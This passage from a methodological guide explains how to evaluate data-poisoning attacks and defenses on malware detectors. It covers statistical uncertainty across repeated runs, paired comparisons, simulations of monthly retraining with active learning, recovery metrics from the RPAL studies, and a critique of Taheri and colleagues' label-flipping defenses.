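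3. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the success rate of the same files or triggers on all three models.
4. Recovery by the main metric, unless the attack did too little damage for the ratio to mean anything.
5. For a defense that removes or relabels data, the number of poisoned and unpoisoned samples it changed.

Each figure needs a measure of its uncertainty, and an experiment that retrains the detector every month needs the figures for each month.

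## Repeated runs and the size of the uncertainty

Two runs of the same attack against the same defense can give different results. The attack success rate may be 10% in one run and 30% in the next because the experimenter poisoned different files or the network started from different weights. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the comparison and estimate how much of the gap between two defenses could be due to chance.

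### Where chance enters

| Source | What differs from run to run |
|---|---|
| Data split | Which files are used for training and testing |
| Poison | Which files the attacker mislabels or alters |
| Trusted set | Which verified files the defense receives |
| Training | A network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the files |
| Defense | Random choices of its own, such as the noise that PBP adds to a network's weights |
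| Tuning | Which settings the search happens to try |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources on five image, text and protein tasks. They changed one source at a time, with 200 random seeds for each source in the training process. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training examples and repeating the search for good settings each produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

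Many researchers repeat only the training, with a new seed each time. This leaves out the largest source of uncertainty and, for some detectors, almost all of it. A linear support vector machine, for example, reaches practically the same solution every time it trains on the same data, so ten runs would give nearly identical results and a standard deviation close to zero. That standard deviation doesn't measure how much the results would change with other poisoned files.

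What should vary between runs depends on the claim. To test how reliably a defense repairs one poisoned dataset, the experimenter keeps that dataset and varies only the randomness in training and in the defense. A claim about an attack in general requires a new data split, new poison and a new trusted set in each run, while the attack method, the number of poisoned files and the rule for setting thresholds stay fixed. The hardware and software should also stay fixed, because Bouthillier and colleagues got different results with different graphics processors and different versions of the same software library.

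They also recommend drawing many random test sets instead of using one fixed set. This isn't possible in a time-ordered malware test, but for each cutoff date the experimenter can train the detector in each run on a different random four-fifths of the files from before that date.

### The same poisoned datasets for every defense

Some poisoned datasets are harder to repair than others, so if defenses are tested on different ones, the comparison partly reflects luck in which datasets each one got. Each run should therefore use the same data for all the models, and the experimenter should compare the defenses within that run. An adaptive attack is a partial exception because its poison is designed for a particular defense, but the defenses can still share the split, the targets and the number of poisoned files.

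Here are invented attack success rates for two defenses on the same ten poisoned datasets. Lower is better.

| Run | Defense A | Defense B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% | 3 |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 5 |
| 3 | 18% | 15% | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 6 |
| 5 | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| 6 | 38% | 33% | 5 |
| 7 | 22% | 18% | 4 |
| 8 | 15% | 12% | 3 |
| 9 | 28% | 23% | 5 |
| 10 | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Average | 21.8% | 17.8% | 4.0 |
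| Standard deviation | 8.9 | 7.9 | 1.25 |

The standard deviation *s* describes how much single runs vary. The standard error, *s*/√*n* for *n* independent runs, describes how precisely the runs determine the average. A 95% confidence interval for the average is

average ± *t* × *s*/√*n*,

where *t* is 2.26 for ten runs and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

This gives intervals of 15.4% to 28.2% for defense A and 12.1% to 23.5% for defense B. B did better in all ten runs, although the wide overlap between these intervals could suggest that the defenses are equally good. The interval for the difference is 4.0 ± 2.26 × 1.25/√10, or 3.1 to 4.9 percentage points, which is well above zero.

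If the two defenses had been tested on different datasets, the standard deviation of the difference would have been √(8.9² + 7.9²), or about 12 points instead of 1.25. The interval would have run from about −4 to 12. Without pairing, the experimenter would have needed more than 900 runs of each defense to estimate the difference as precisely as these ten pairs did.

Both the standard deviation and the interval belong in the results. The interval for the difference shows that B is better on average. But a company will probably do only one training run at a time, and B's attack success rate ranged from 7% to 33% across runs.

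### Ten trials of each defense

For their review of backdoor defenses, Abad and colleagues ran ten independent trials of each defense on one type of network, using a common backdoor attack called BadNets and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Accuracy on clean images was steady for most of the defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

Measuring attack success may therefore take far more runs than measuring accuracy. The trials cover only one dataset and one attack, but they make it hard to trust any comparison of attack success based on a single run.

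One likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor tends either to survive a defense or to disappear. If the attack success rate is 2% in five runs and 90% in the other five, the average is 46%, which is far from the result of any run. Experimenters should plot or list every run and, where the results fall into two groups, report how often the defense failed.

The review recommends reporting the average with its standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the runs) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). The coefficient of variation suits attack success rates poorly. A defense with a 1% attack success rate and a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one with a 50% rate and a standard deviation of 10 points has a coefficient of 20%. The first defense is clearly better, but its coefficient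 makes it look five times less stable.

### Runs that share data

The formula for the standard error assumes that the runs are independent. Runs that share a split, a set of poisoned files or a choice of settings tend to err in the same direction. If each run has variance *V* and any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average over *k* runs is

*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

The first term shrinks as runs are added, but the second approaches *ρV*. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 5.9 points after 10 runs and still 5.7 after 100. If the runs were independent, the standard errors would be 2.5 and 0.8 points.

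Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs gave an average no more reliable than two fully independent runs would have given. Varying everything except the settings gave a more reliable average, equivalent to that of between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for settings every time. Malware experimenters can reasonably tune each defense once and then vary the rest.

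Random splits of a single dataset are correlated too. If each run trains on 80% of the files, any two training sets have most of their files in common, so the results resemble each other more than results from separately collected datasets would. The spread between runs then understates the real uncertainty. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for this. In place of *s*²/*k*, the variance of the average becomes

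*s*² × (1/*k* + test files/training files).

For ten runs with 80% training and 20% test files, the factor in parentheses is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which makes the standard error 1.87 times as large. If the ten runs in the table above came from such splits, the interval for the difference would widen from 3.1–4.9 to 2.3–5.7 points, and Defense B would still be better. Adding more splits can't reduce the standard error below half of *s*, because the dataset contains limited information.

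The correction is approximate because it relies on a guess at the correlation, based on the sizes of the two sets. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) proves that, for k-fold cross-validation, the most popular kind of resampling, no method can estimate the variance without bias for every distribution of data. The correction also doesn't directly apply to a time-ordered test, in which all runs with the same cutoff date share the same later files. Three or four cutoff dates are too few for a dependable interval across dates.

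Treating repeated training runs on the same poisoned data as independent causes a similar error. A tester who creates ten poisoned datasets and trains five times on each has 50 results but only ten independent draws of the poison. The tester should average the five results for each dataset and use the ten averages in the formula.

### Small counts

A targeted attack may have only a few dozen targets, which limits what even a perfectly repeatable experiment can show. Suppose a poisoned model misjudges 29 of 30 targets, or 96.7%. The textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from 90% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

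(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If the attacker had picked other targets of the same kind, the success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

Ten training runs tested on the same 30 targets produce 300 verdicts, but those verdicts cover only 30 files. If 290 of them were wrong, a Wilson interval based on 300 verdicts would be 94% to 98%, which is too narrow because the same files appear in every run. More runs help measure how much the result depends on training, but finding out whether it holds for other files requires more targets.

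Two defenses tested on the same targets should again be compared target by target. Suppose the attack succeeds on 29 of 30 targets under one defense and on 24 under a second, which also protects every target the first one does. The defenses then differ on five targets, and all five favor the second. If each difference were equally likely to favor either defense, the probability that all five would favor the same one is 2/2⁵, or 6.3%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gap of 17 percentage points could still be due to chance.

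Counts of zero are easy to misread as well. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign files, its true false positive rate *f* could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 3,000 files without a false alarm would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

One false alarm would raise the bound to 0.16%. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the test would need about 30,000 benign files with no false alarms. These figures assume the files are independent. If the 3,000 files are ten slightly different versions each of 300 programs, the bound could be closer to 1%.

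### What a plus-or-minus figure measures

The spread in a figure such as 99.14 ± 0.03 may come from different experimental settings, though readers tend to assume it comes from repeated runs. In the Bi-Iocane study, Yang and colleagues give the F1 scores of poisoned models on clean test files in this form, and a note to the table explains that they calculated the spread over the five poisoning rates. A small spread therefore means that more poison barely changed the score. They report no repeated runs for either the attack or the defenses, so their results don't show how much the score would vary if they trained the same model again on the same data.

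Chance may have noticeably affected their results. With labels from Microsoft Defender, the detector that reads a program's instruction codes had an average F1 score of 94.10% when poisoned and 93.48% when clean. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused this gain of 0.62 percentage points, yet the gain is larger than the poisoned models' average losses across all detectors, which were 0.06 to 0.15 points. The conclusion that the attack does little visible harm to ordinary performance still holds, but the exact losses mean very little.

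The attack success rates also fluctuate as the number of poisoned files increases. With labels from the 13 antivirus engines, MalConv2, a detector that reads raw bytes, misclassified 58 of the 60 targets with 25 poisoned files per target, 42 with 50, and 52 with 100. The targets were the same each time, so the choice of targets can't explain the drop from 58 to 42. Unless more poison weakens the attack, the cause is probably chance in training or in how the poisoned copies were made.

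A table should state what each ± figure covers, how many runs it is based on, and whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. For ten independent runs, the standard deviation is more than three times the standard error, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the uncertainty by that factor.

### Many comparisons

If an experimenter tests 20 differences at the 5% level and none is real, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Poisoning studies quickly reach that many tests. Six defenses form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair under four attacks takes 60 tests.

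The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 15 pairs each *p*-value has to be below 0.33%. Defense B's ten wins out of ten would still pass, because two equal defenses would produce a result that one-sided with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 0.2%. Nine wins out of nine would fail, at 0.4%. Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It tests the smallest *p*-value against 5%/15, the next against 5%/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

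A better way to reduce the problem is to make fewer comparisons. The experimenter can name one main comparison before the first run, such as the new defense versus the best existing defense at a 1% poisoning rate, and label all the others exploratory.

A study that uses several datasets also needs a rule for combining the results. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the standard tests for comparing methods across datasets have little power with the three to five datasets that most studies use. They describe an alternative rule that accepts a method only if it does better on every dataset. With two malware collections, a study that claims a defense does better on both must pass the 5% test on each, but it needs to correct for multiple comparisons only if it claims that the defense does better on at least one.

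Yang and colleagues' table of defenses shows why isolated successes deserve suspicion. With labels from the 13 engines, the table covers 48 combinations of six defenses and eight detectors. In the best result, a filter cut the attack's success against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. But in seven of the 48 combinations, the attack succeeded more often with the defense than without it. The best of 48 results is usually partly luck and tends to be weaker when repeated, so somebody should repeat this combination with new seeds before recommending the filter for that detector.

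### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how much the paired differences vary and on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A pilot experiment can supply the first figure:

1. Run both defenses on five to ten poisoned datasets and calculate the standard deviation *s* of the differences.
2. Choose *δ*, the smallest difference worth detecting.
3. Calculate *n* = 7.85 × (*s*/*δ*)² and add two runs, because the formula is slightly too optimistic for small samples.

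The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ* at the 5% significance level. If *s* is 4 points and *δ* is 3 points, *n* is 14, so the experimenter needs 16 runs.

A small pilot can easily underestimate *s*. To be 80% confident of not underestimating the variation, the experimenter should multiply *s* by 1.56 after a five-run pilot or by 1.29 after a ten-run pilot. This raises the requirement from 16 runs to 36 or 26, respectively, so five extra pilot runs could save ten runs later.

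Bouthillier and colleagues measure how often one method beats the other and suggest 75% of runs as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. By their formula, detecting this with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives takes 29 runs. With only ten runs, the same formula requires one method to win about 92% of the time. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and reported an improvement in about 10% of the cases where there was none. Their measure works best alongside the average difference, because a defense that always wins by a tenth of a point would still score 100%.

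All these calculations assume independent runs. Random 80/20 splits of a single dataset aren't independent, and the corrected standard error can't fall below *s*/2, or 2 points in the example. Detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% probability requires a standard error of about 1.1 points, so no number of runs would be enough. The experimenter has to get more data or settle for detecting larger differences.

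Sixteen runs each of six defenses, the clean model and the poisoned model require training 128 detectors for one attack at one poisoning rate. It therefore makes sense to use most of the runs for the main comparison and perhaps five for each of the others, which will have wider intervals. The experimenter should fix the number of runs before looking at which defense is ahead, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant produces false discoveries far more often than 5% of the time.

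## Simulating detectors that are retrained every month

Developers retrain malware detectors regularly, perhaps every month, after labeling some of the files that arrive and adding them to the training data. An experiment that poisons the data, retrains once and tests once covers only one round of this process. It can't show whether the poison's effect would fade even without a defense as newly labeled files are added, or whether a defense that works at first would fail months later.

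Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They trained a detector on a year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months on new apps. Over seven years, a detector that nobody updated missed 38% of the malware on average. Their method, which used 200 newly labeled apps a month, missed 9%.

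Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) ran the same method on newer Google Play apps in *More Is Never Less*, training on 2021 and testing from July 2022 to December 2024. With 400 new labels a month, its average F1 score was 0.381, whereas Chen and colleagues had reached 0.858 with as many labels on apps from mid-2020 to the end of 2021. Drift is probably only part of the reason. In the newer test apps, 85% of the distinct strings never occurred in the training year, but the two studies also selected malware differently. Chen and colleagues used malware that more than 15 antivirus engines flag, while Herzog and colleagues required only two, which lets in many more doubtful apps.

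### The monthly loop

A simulation replays a dated collection in time order:

1. Train the clean, poisoned and defended models on the first year of files.
2. Test each model on the next month's files, before revealing any of their labels.
3. Let each model choose a fixed number of those files for labeling.
4. Reveal the labels of the chosen files only, and add these files to that model's training data.
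5. Retrain each model and go on to the following month.

Chen and colleagues tuned their settings by running this loop on the six months after the training year, and reported results only for later months.

The simulation also needs to specify how often the defense runs. A filter that deletes 5% of the training set does limited harm if it runs once, but if it runs every month on everything collected so far, only about 54% of the original files remain after a year.

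The experimenter also has to choose between a cold start, which trains a new model from scratch on all the data, and a warm start, which continues from last month's weights. Chen and colleagues found that a warm start suited their method better, because a few hundred new files have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones. But for one rival method given 400 labels a month, a warm start lowered the F1 score from 0.779 to 0.680. If a defense deletes poisoned data and then starts warm, the model keeps weights that the poison helped to shape, so a filtering defense needs at least one cold start.

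Comparing a retrained detector with two reference models shows how much the updates contribute. Manca and colleagues used one model that was never updated and one that received the label of every new app. Their data had 6,250 apps per quarter, and labeling 625 of them was enough for most selection methods to nearly match full labeling.

Some developers might retrain only when they notice drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed schedule. If a poisoning experiment uses drift-triggered retraining, the clean and poisoned models could retrain at different times, so the report should give each model's retraining dates.

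### Choosing files by uncertainty

Active learning means letting the model choose which files the analysts label. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique against concept drift. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the files on which the model is least sure. If *p* is the model's estimated probability that file *x* is malicious, its uncertainty is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

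A file with *p* = 0.52 has an uncertainty of 0.48 and one with *p* = 0.97 has 0.03, so an analyst with time for one file would get the first. Manca and colleagues list three versions of the rule, based on the model's top probability, the margin between its top two probabilities, and entropy. With only two classes, all three rank the files in the same order, so testing them separately adds nothing.

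Uncertainty sampling can't find errors that the model makes confidently. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that Chen and colleagues' detectors missed. A support vector machine with uncertainty sampling never selected a Mecor app for labeling, and its F1 score stayed low for the rest of the year. Chen and colleagues' own method, which also checks whether an app's nearest neighbors have conflicting labels, selected some Mecor apps in June, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in a month.

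A successful backdoor may produce the same kind of confident error. The poisoned model confidently classifies malware with the trigger as benign, so uncertainty-based active learning would not select it for labeling. Evidence that active learning repairs random label flips is therefore only weak evidence that it repairs backdoors.

### Measuring recovery over time

McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *RPAL*, tested whether ordinary retraining repairs a poisoned detector without any defense. They define recovery as convergence with a model that was never poisoned, which here is the clean model going through the same monthly updates. Unlike the recovery ratio for a single test, RPAL's measures show when the gap closes and whether it stays closed:

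- The tolerance margin is how far the poisoned model may score below the clean one and still count as recovered.
- The intercept is the first month in which the poisoned model is within the margin.
- The recovery rate is the share of months, from the intercept on, in which it is within the margin.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 0.05:

| Month | Clean model, F1 | Poisoned model, F1 | Gap | Within 0.05? |
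|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.14 | No |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 | No |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | No |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 | No |

The intercept is month 4. Three of the five months from then on are within the margin, so the recovery rate is 60%. With a margin of 0.10, the intercept would be month 3 and the recovery rate 100%. With a margin of 0.03, the model would never recover. The experimenter should therefore fix the margin in advance or report results for several margins.

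### What RPAL found

The 2023 study used 129,728 Android apps, 10% of them malware, to test the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid. The team trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the 24 months of 2015 and 2016. They flipped 2% to 16% of the training labels, then used uncertainty sampling to select 2% to 16% of the new apps for labeling. Each table cell gives the intercept in months and the recovery rate, at a margin of 0.02.

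| Detector and share of new apps labeled | 2% flipped | 4% flipped | 8% flipped | 16% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2% | 9; 62% | 16; 44% | 21; 50% | Over 24; 0% |
| Drebin, 4% | 8; 82% | 12; 62% | 19; 33% | Over 24; 0% |
| Drebin, 8% | 7; 78% | 8; 71% | 14; 64% | Over 24; 0% |
| Drebin, 16% | 4; 86% | 10; 80% | 14; 82% | 19; 67% |
| MaMaDroid, 2% | 9; 75% | 11; 64% | 19; 83% | 21; 75% |
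| MaMaDroid, 4% | 9; 88% | 11; 64% | 11; 71% | 22; 67% |
| MaMaDroid, 8% | 2; 74% | 7; 50% | 14; 64% | 24; 100% |
| MaMaDroid, 16% | 3; 73% | 12; 85% | 16; 89% | 21; 75% |

More poison delayed recovery in almost every case. When the poisoning and labeling rates rose together, Drebin's intercept went from 9 months to 12, 14 and then 19, and McFadden and colleagues conclude that poisoning affects the intercept more strongly than labeling does. But the attacker flips a percentage of a whole year's labels, while the analysts label a percentage of one month's apps. If the number of apps is the same every month, analysts who label at the same percentage need 12 months to supply as many correct labels as the attacker falsified.

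The higher poisoning rates are also more severe than they sound. The team kept the class distribution constant while flipping labels. If that means equal numbers of flips in each direction, flipping 16% of all labels changes the labels of 8% of the apps from malicious to benign. Since only 10% of the apps are malware, four-fifths of the malware would be labeled benign.

MaMaDroid's 100% recovery rate is based on a single month, because it came within the margin in month 24, the last one. The percentages in the table fit only if the intercept month is counted. Drebin's 33% means it was within the margin in two months out of six, one of them the intercept month. A recovery rate should always be reported with the number of months it covers.

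The team counts a detector as recovering better if it has both an earlier intercept and a higher recovery rate. MaMaDroid recovered better in eight of the 16 settings, and in the other eight each detector did better on one measure. Drebin still had the higher F1 score 96.5% of the time. The team attributes MaMaDroid's better recovery to the detectors' features. MaMaDroid's lower scores may also contribute, because a score that starts low has less room to fall, so the detector's two curves can't be as far apart.

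*The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) is the larger follow-up. It covers 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training on 2014, and tests the same range of rates on a linear support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network. At a margin of 0.05, the average intercept was 9 months and the average recovery rate was 70%. On average, then, a poisoned detector stayed clearly below the clean one for most of a year, and afterwards still fell outside the margin in almost a third of the months.

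The average recovery rate was 53% at a margin of 0.01 and 42% at a margin of zero. At a margin of zero, even full recovery would give a rate of around 50%, because two equally good models would each be ahead about half the time.

All three classifiers were able to recover, with average recovery rates between 65% and 73% at the 0.05 margin. The amounts of poison and labeling affected recovery more than the choice of classifier did.

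An average intercept also depends on how runs that never recover are counted. In the 2023 table, Drebin with 16% flipped labels recovered in only one of four settings, in month 19. Leaving out the other three gives an average of 19 months, while counting them as month 25 gives 23.5. Reporting the share of runs that recovered by months 6, 12 and 24 is clearer. The months within a run are also not independent repetitions, because each month's training data includes the previous month's.

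### When the clean model gets worse

New labels dilute the poison much more slowly than one would expect from the intercepts. The 2014–2018 collection has about 52,000 apps a year. Flipping 8% of a year's labels creates roughly 4,150 false ones, and labeling 8% of the new apps adds about 350 labels a month. After nine months, about 7.5% of all labels are still false, down from 8%. If the gap has closed by then, something besides dilution must have contributed. The new labels may have a disproportionate effect because they are recent and lie near the decision boundary, or the clean model's performance may have declined.

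Suppose nobody retrains either model:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, F1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Poisoned model, F1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With a margin of 0.05, the poisoned model counts as recovered in month 6, even though it got worse every month. The gap shrank because the clean model's score fell by 0.24 and the poisoned model's by only 0.08. Retraining slows this decay but rarely stops it, so the same effect can occur to a lesser degree in a full simulation.

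The plots of McFadden and colleagues include models without active learning, but their intercept and recovery rate don't take these models into account. An experimenter should run an unretrained clean model and an unretrained poisoned model alongside the updated ones. If the gap between the unretrained models closes as quickly as the gap between the updated ones, the recovery should not be attributed to the new labels. It also helps to require a minimum F1 score before calling a model recovered, because a margin of 0.05 is about 6% of a clean score of 0.90 but 13% of the 0.381 that Herzog and colleagues measured.

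A retraining defense then has to beat passive recovery, the team's term for recovery that is a by-product of updates made for another purpose. If the undefended model recovers in month 9 and the defended one in month 2, the benefit of the defense is the additional malware it catches between those months, minus any extra false alarms over the whole period.

### Poison that arrives every month

In RPAL, the attacker acts once, before the first update, but a real attacker could keep uploading files. The 2024 study lists time-aware poisoning as an open research direction. Active learning gives attackers a way to get their files into the training set. Chen and colleagues warn that somebody could submit apps designed to make the detector uncertain, which would shift its decision boundary even if analysts labeled them correctly. They call defending active learning against this an open problem.

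Two studies from 2026 test parts of this kind of simulation. In one, Herzog and colleagues let an attacker add harmless code to every malicious app from January 2022 on until the detector classifies it as benign. The modified apps replace the originals in the pool from which the model selects 400 apps to be labeled each month. In a harder version, the attacker keeps adding code until the model is also too confident about the app to select it for labeling. The labels stay correct, so this is evasion that also affects retraining.

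| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, modified malware every month | F1, attacker also avoids selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 0.381 | 0.072 | 0.028 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

The feedback greatly reduced the attack's success against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded on all the malware that DRMD had detected when the modified apps never entered training, but on only 26% when they did. A test without monthly updates would have made DRMD look as vulnerable as the method of Chen and colleagues, against which the attack's success rate was still 83% with feedback. MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' own detector, can't be evaded this way because adding content to an app never lowers its malware score. They point out that this property doesn't prevent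 data poisoning.

The other study, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), does use poison. It tested a clean-label backdoor on a classifier paired with a drift detector, which sends the 500 least familiar files to an analyst. Malware with the trigger succeeds only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector doesn't select it. More poison sometimes lowered the average success rate over 30 runs. The team attributes this to the drift detector having to tell the many poisoned files apart, and so learning to place files with the trigger farther from ordinary benign ones. The attack covered only one retraining, in which every added file was poisoned, so it is unclear whether the effect would last through months of mixed data.

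Neither study adds false labels month after month, and Yang and colleagues varied the amount of poison in their Bi-Iocane tests without simulating monthly updates. In a test that does add them monthly, the poisoning rate depends on which files each update uses. Suppose the training set has 50,000 files and the attacker gets false labels onto 40 of the 400 files added this month. A cold start trains on all 50,400 files, so the new poison makes up 0.08% of the training data. Herzog and colleagues update their own models on the 400 new files alone, so the same 40 files would make up 10%. A report on such a test should give the number of files the attacker uploads each month, how many of them the model selects, how many of those get a false label, and which data each update uses.

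The poisoned model will also select different files for analysts to examine than the clean model does. Each poisoned file they examine takes the place of another file, so poisoned files can crowd out useful ones even when labeled correctly. To separate this displacement from the effect of the poison itself, the experimenter can train a second poisoned model on the same ordinary files as the clean model, plus the poisoned files.

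If every month's data contains poison, the detector may not make a lasting recovery that can be timed. The average gap and the worst month are then more informative, and the intercept should be counted from the month the attack ends.

### When the analysts' labels are wrong

Most simulations have no analyst to label the selected apps. Chen and colleagues instead treated each app's VirusTotal label at the time of their study as the truth, assuming that verdicts become correct over time. A detector simulated in 2014 therefore learns from later verdicts, whereas a real defender would have had to use the verdicts available that month or wait. *ActDroid* (2024) simulates this wait and reports that modeling choices can be misleading if they don't account for labeling delays.

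Label errors are probably also more common among the files that active learning selects, because files that confuse the detector are often ones that antivirus engines disagree about. If 3% of all labels are wrong, the rate among the 400 selected files could be much higher. An attacker can exploit these errors. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, describes earlier work that compromised active learning by placing files on the decision boundary when the labeler was unreliable. *Experts still needed* (2024) studies long-term active learning for Android with noisy labels, whether the noise comes from mistakes or attacks.

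Removing the analyst doesn't solve the problem. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, updated itself using its own verdicts. Chen and colleagues report that later work found it quickly poisoned itself.

A simulation can include both kinds of error by giving every model the label each file had at the time, with the true delay, and then adding the attacker's false labels for the poisoned and defended models only. The gap between the curves then measures the effect of the attack. If the clean model got perfect labels instead, the gap would also include the effect of the antivirus engines' ordinary mistakes.

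## A published comparison examined and redesigned

Taheri and colleagues compared four defenses against label flipping on Android malware detectors. They posted the study in 2019, and the 2020 journal version added the fourth defense and an appendix with more types of detector. The apps in the study are now well over a decade old, but other researchers have since rerun the attack and cited the defenses. The study is also a good worked example because its tables are detailed enough to check.

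### Flipping labels by silhouette

The attack first splits the training files into two clusters with *k*-means, a method that groups files with similar features. It then computes a silhouette value for each file:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the file's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 8, the silhouette is −0.11, so the file is closer to the cluster it doesn't belong to. The attack flips the label of every file whose silhouette is zero or negative, whether the file is malicious or benign.

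Taheri and colleagues' attack requires the feature vectors of the whole training set and permission to change any label, so it fits an insider better than an outsider. Yet they say the attacker lacks perfect knowledge of the training data and the features.

The number of flipped labels depends on how the files cluster, and neither version of the study reports it, so readers can't tell whether a drop in accuracy came from 2% false labels or 30%. Pontes, Feitosa and colleagues fixed this in their 2023 paper, *Ataques de Mudança de Rótulo no Contexto da Detecção de Malwares Android*, by flipping a set share of the labels, starting with the files that had the lowest silhouette scores. They tested shares from 5% to 30% on seven Android datasets. They also tested random flips and entropy-guided flips, which target the malware that most resembles benign apps.

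They conclude that silhouette flipping does the most damage, but their percentages have different denominators. A rate of 30% means 30% of all training labels for silhouette flips but 30% of the malware for the other two attacks, which is only 3% of all labels in their most unbalanced datasets. A fairer comparison is possible on DefenseDroid, where half of the apps are malware, so flipping 30% of the malware changes about 15% of all labels. The table compares this with silhouette flips at 15%. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

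| Detector | Clean | Random flips | Entropy flips | Silhouette flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With equal numbers of flips, the silhouette attack is still clearly stronger than random flipping but only slightly stronger than the entropy attack, if at all. Pontes and colleagues ran each condition once, and 27% of this dataset is duplicates, so the small differences may be due to chance.

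### Two defenses that learn from validation labels

Both of the defenses that Taheri and colleagues propose use validation files, whose labels the attack never touches.

The label-based defense, LSD, trains three models on the validation files. One is a convolutional neural network (CNN), like the detector. The other two, label propagation and label spreading, pass known labels on to similar files. Each model predicts a label for every training file, and the defense takes a vote among the three predictions and the file's current label.

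The current label has little influence on this vote. If the three models agree, their label wins regardless. If they split two to one, the current label can make the result 3–1 or 2–2, but it can't reverse it. Unless ties go to the current label, which the description doesn't specify, LSD replaces every training label with the majority vote of three models trained on trusted data.

The clustering-based defense, CSD, works as follows:

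1. Train a CNN on the validation files and predict a label for every training file.
2. Calculate four measures of how well two groupings of the same files agree: the Rand index, mutual information, homogeneity and the Fowlkes–Mallows index.
3. Add one training file to the validation files and calculate the four measures again.
4. Accept the file and its label if the four changes add up to no more than 0.1 in either direction.
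5. Repeat the third and fourth steps for every training file, then train the detector on the accepted files.

The threshold of 0.1 looks far too loose. With 1,500 validation files, adding one file on which the groupings disagree lowers the Rand index by at most 2/1,501, or 0.0013. All four changes together come to about 0.02, and they shrink as the validation set grows. Applied literally, the rule would accept practically every file, so the clustering measures would have almost no effect. CSD would amount to labeling the training set with a network trained on the validation set. The released code may apply the rule differently, so anyone reusing CSD should first count how many files the rule rejects.

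### What the study reports

The datasets are Drebin, Contagio and Genome, and the features are API calls, permissions and intents (messages that parts of an app send to request actions). The team split the files at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They trained the detector once on all the features and once on the 300 that a random forest ranked highest.

Besides LSD and CSD, the comparison included nearest-neighbor relabeling and a defense based on a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN defense alters malware until a model classifies it as benign, then adds it to the training data. This is essentially adversarial retraining, so it was a weak baseline for defending against false labels.

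The table gives the share of Drebin malware that the detector missed when it used all the features.

| | API calls | Permissions | Intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defense | 16.59% | 10.71% | 49.21% |
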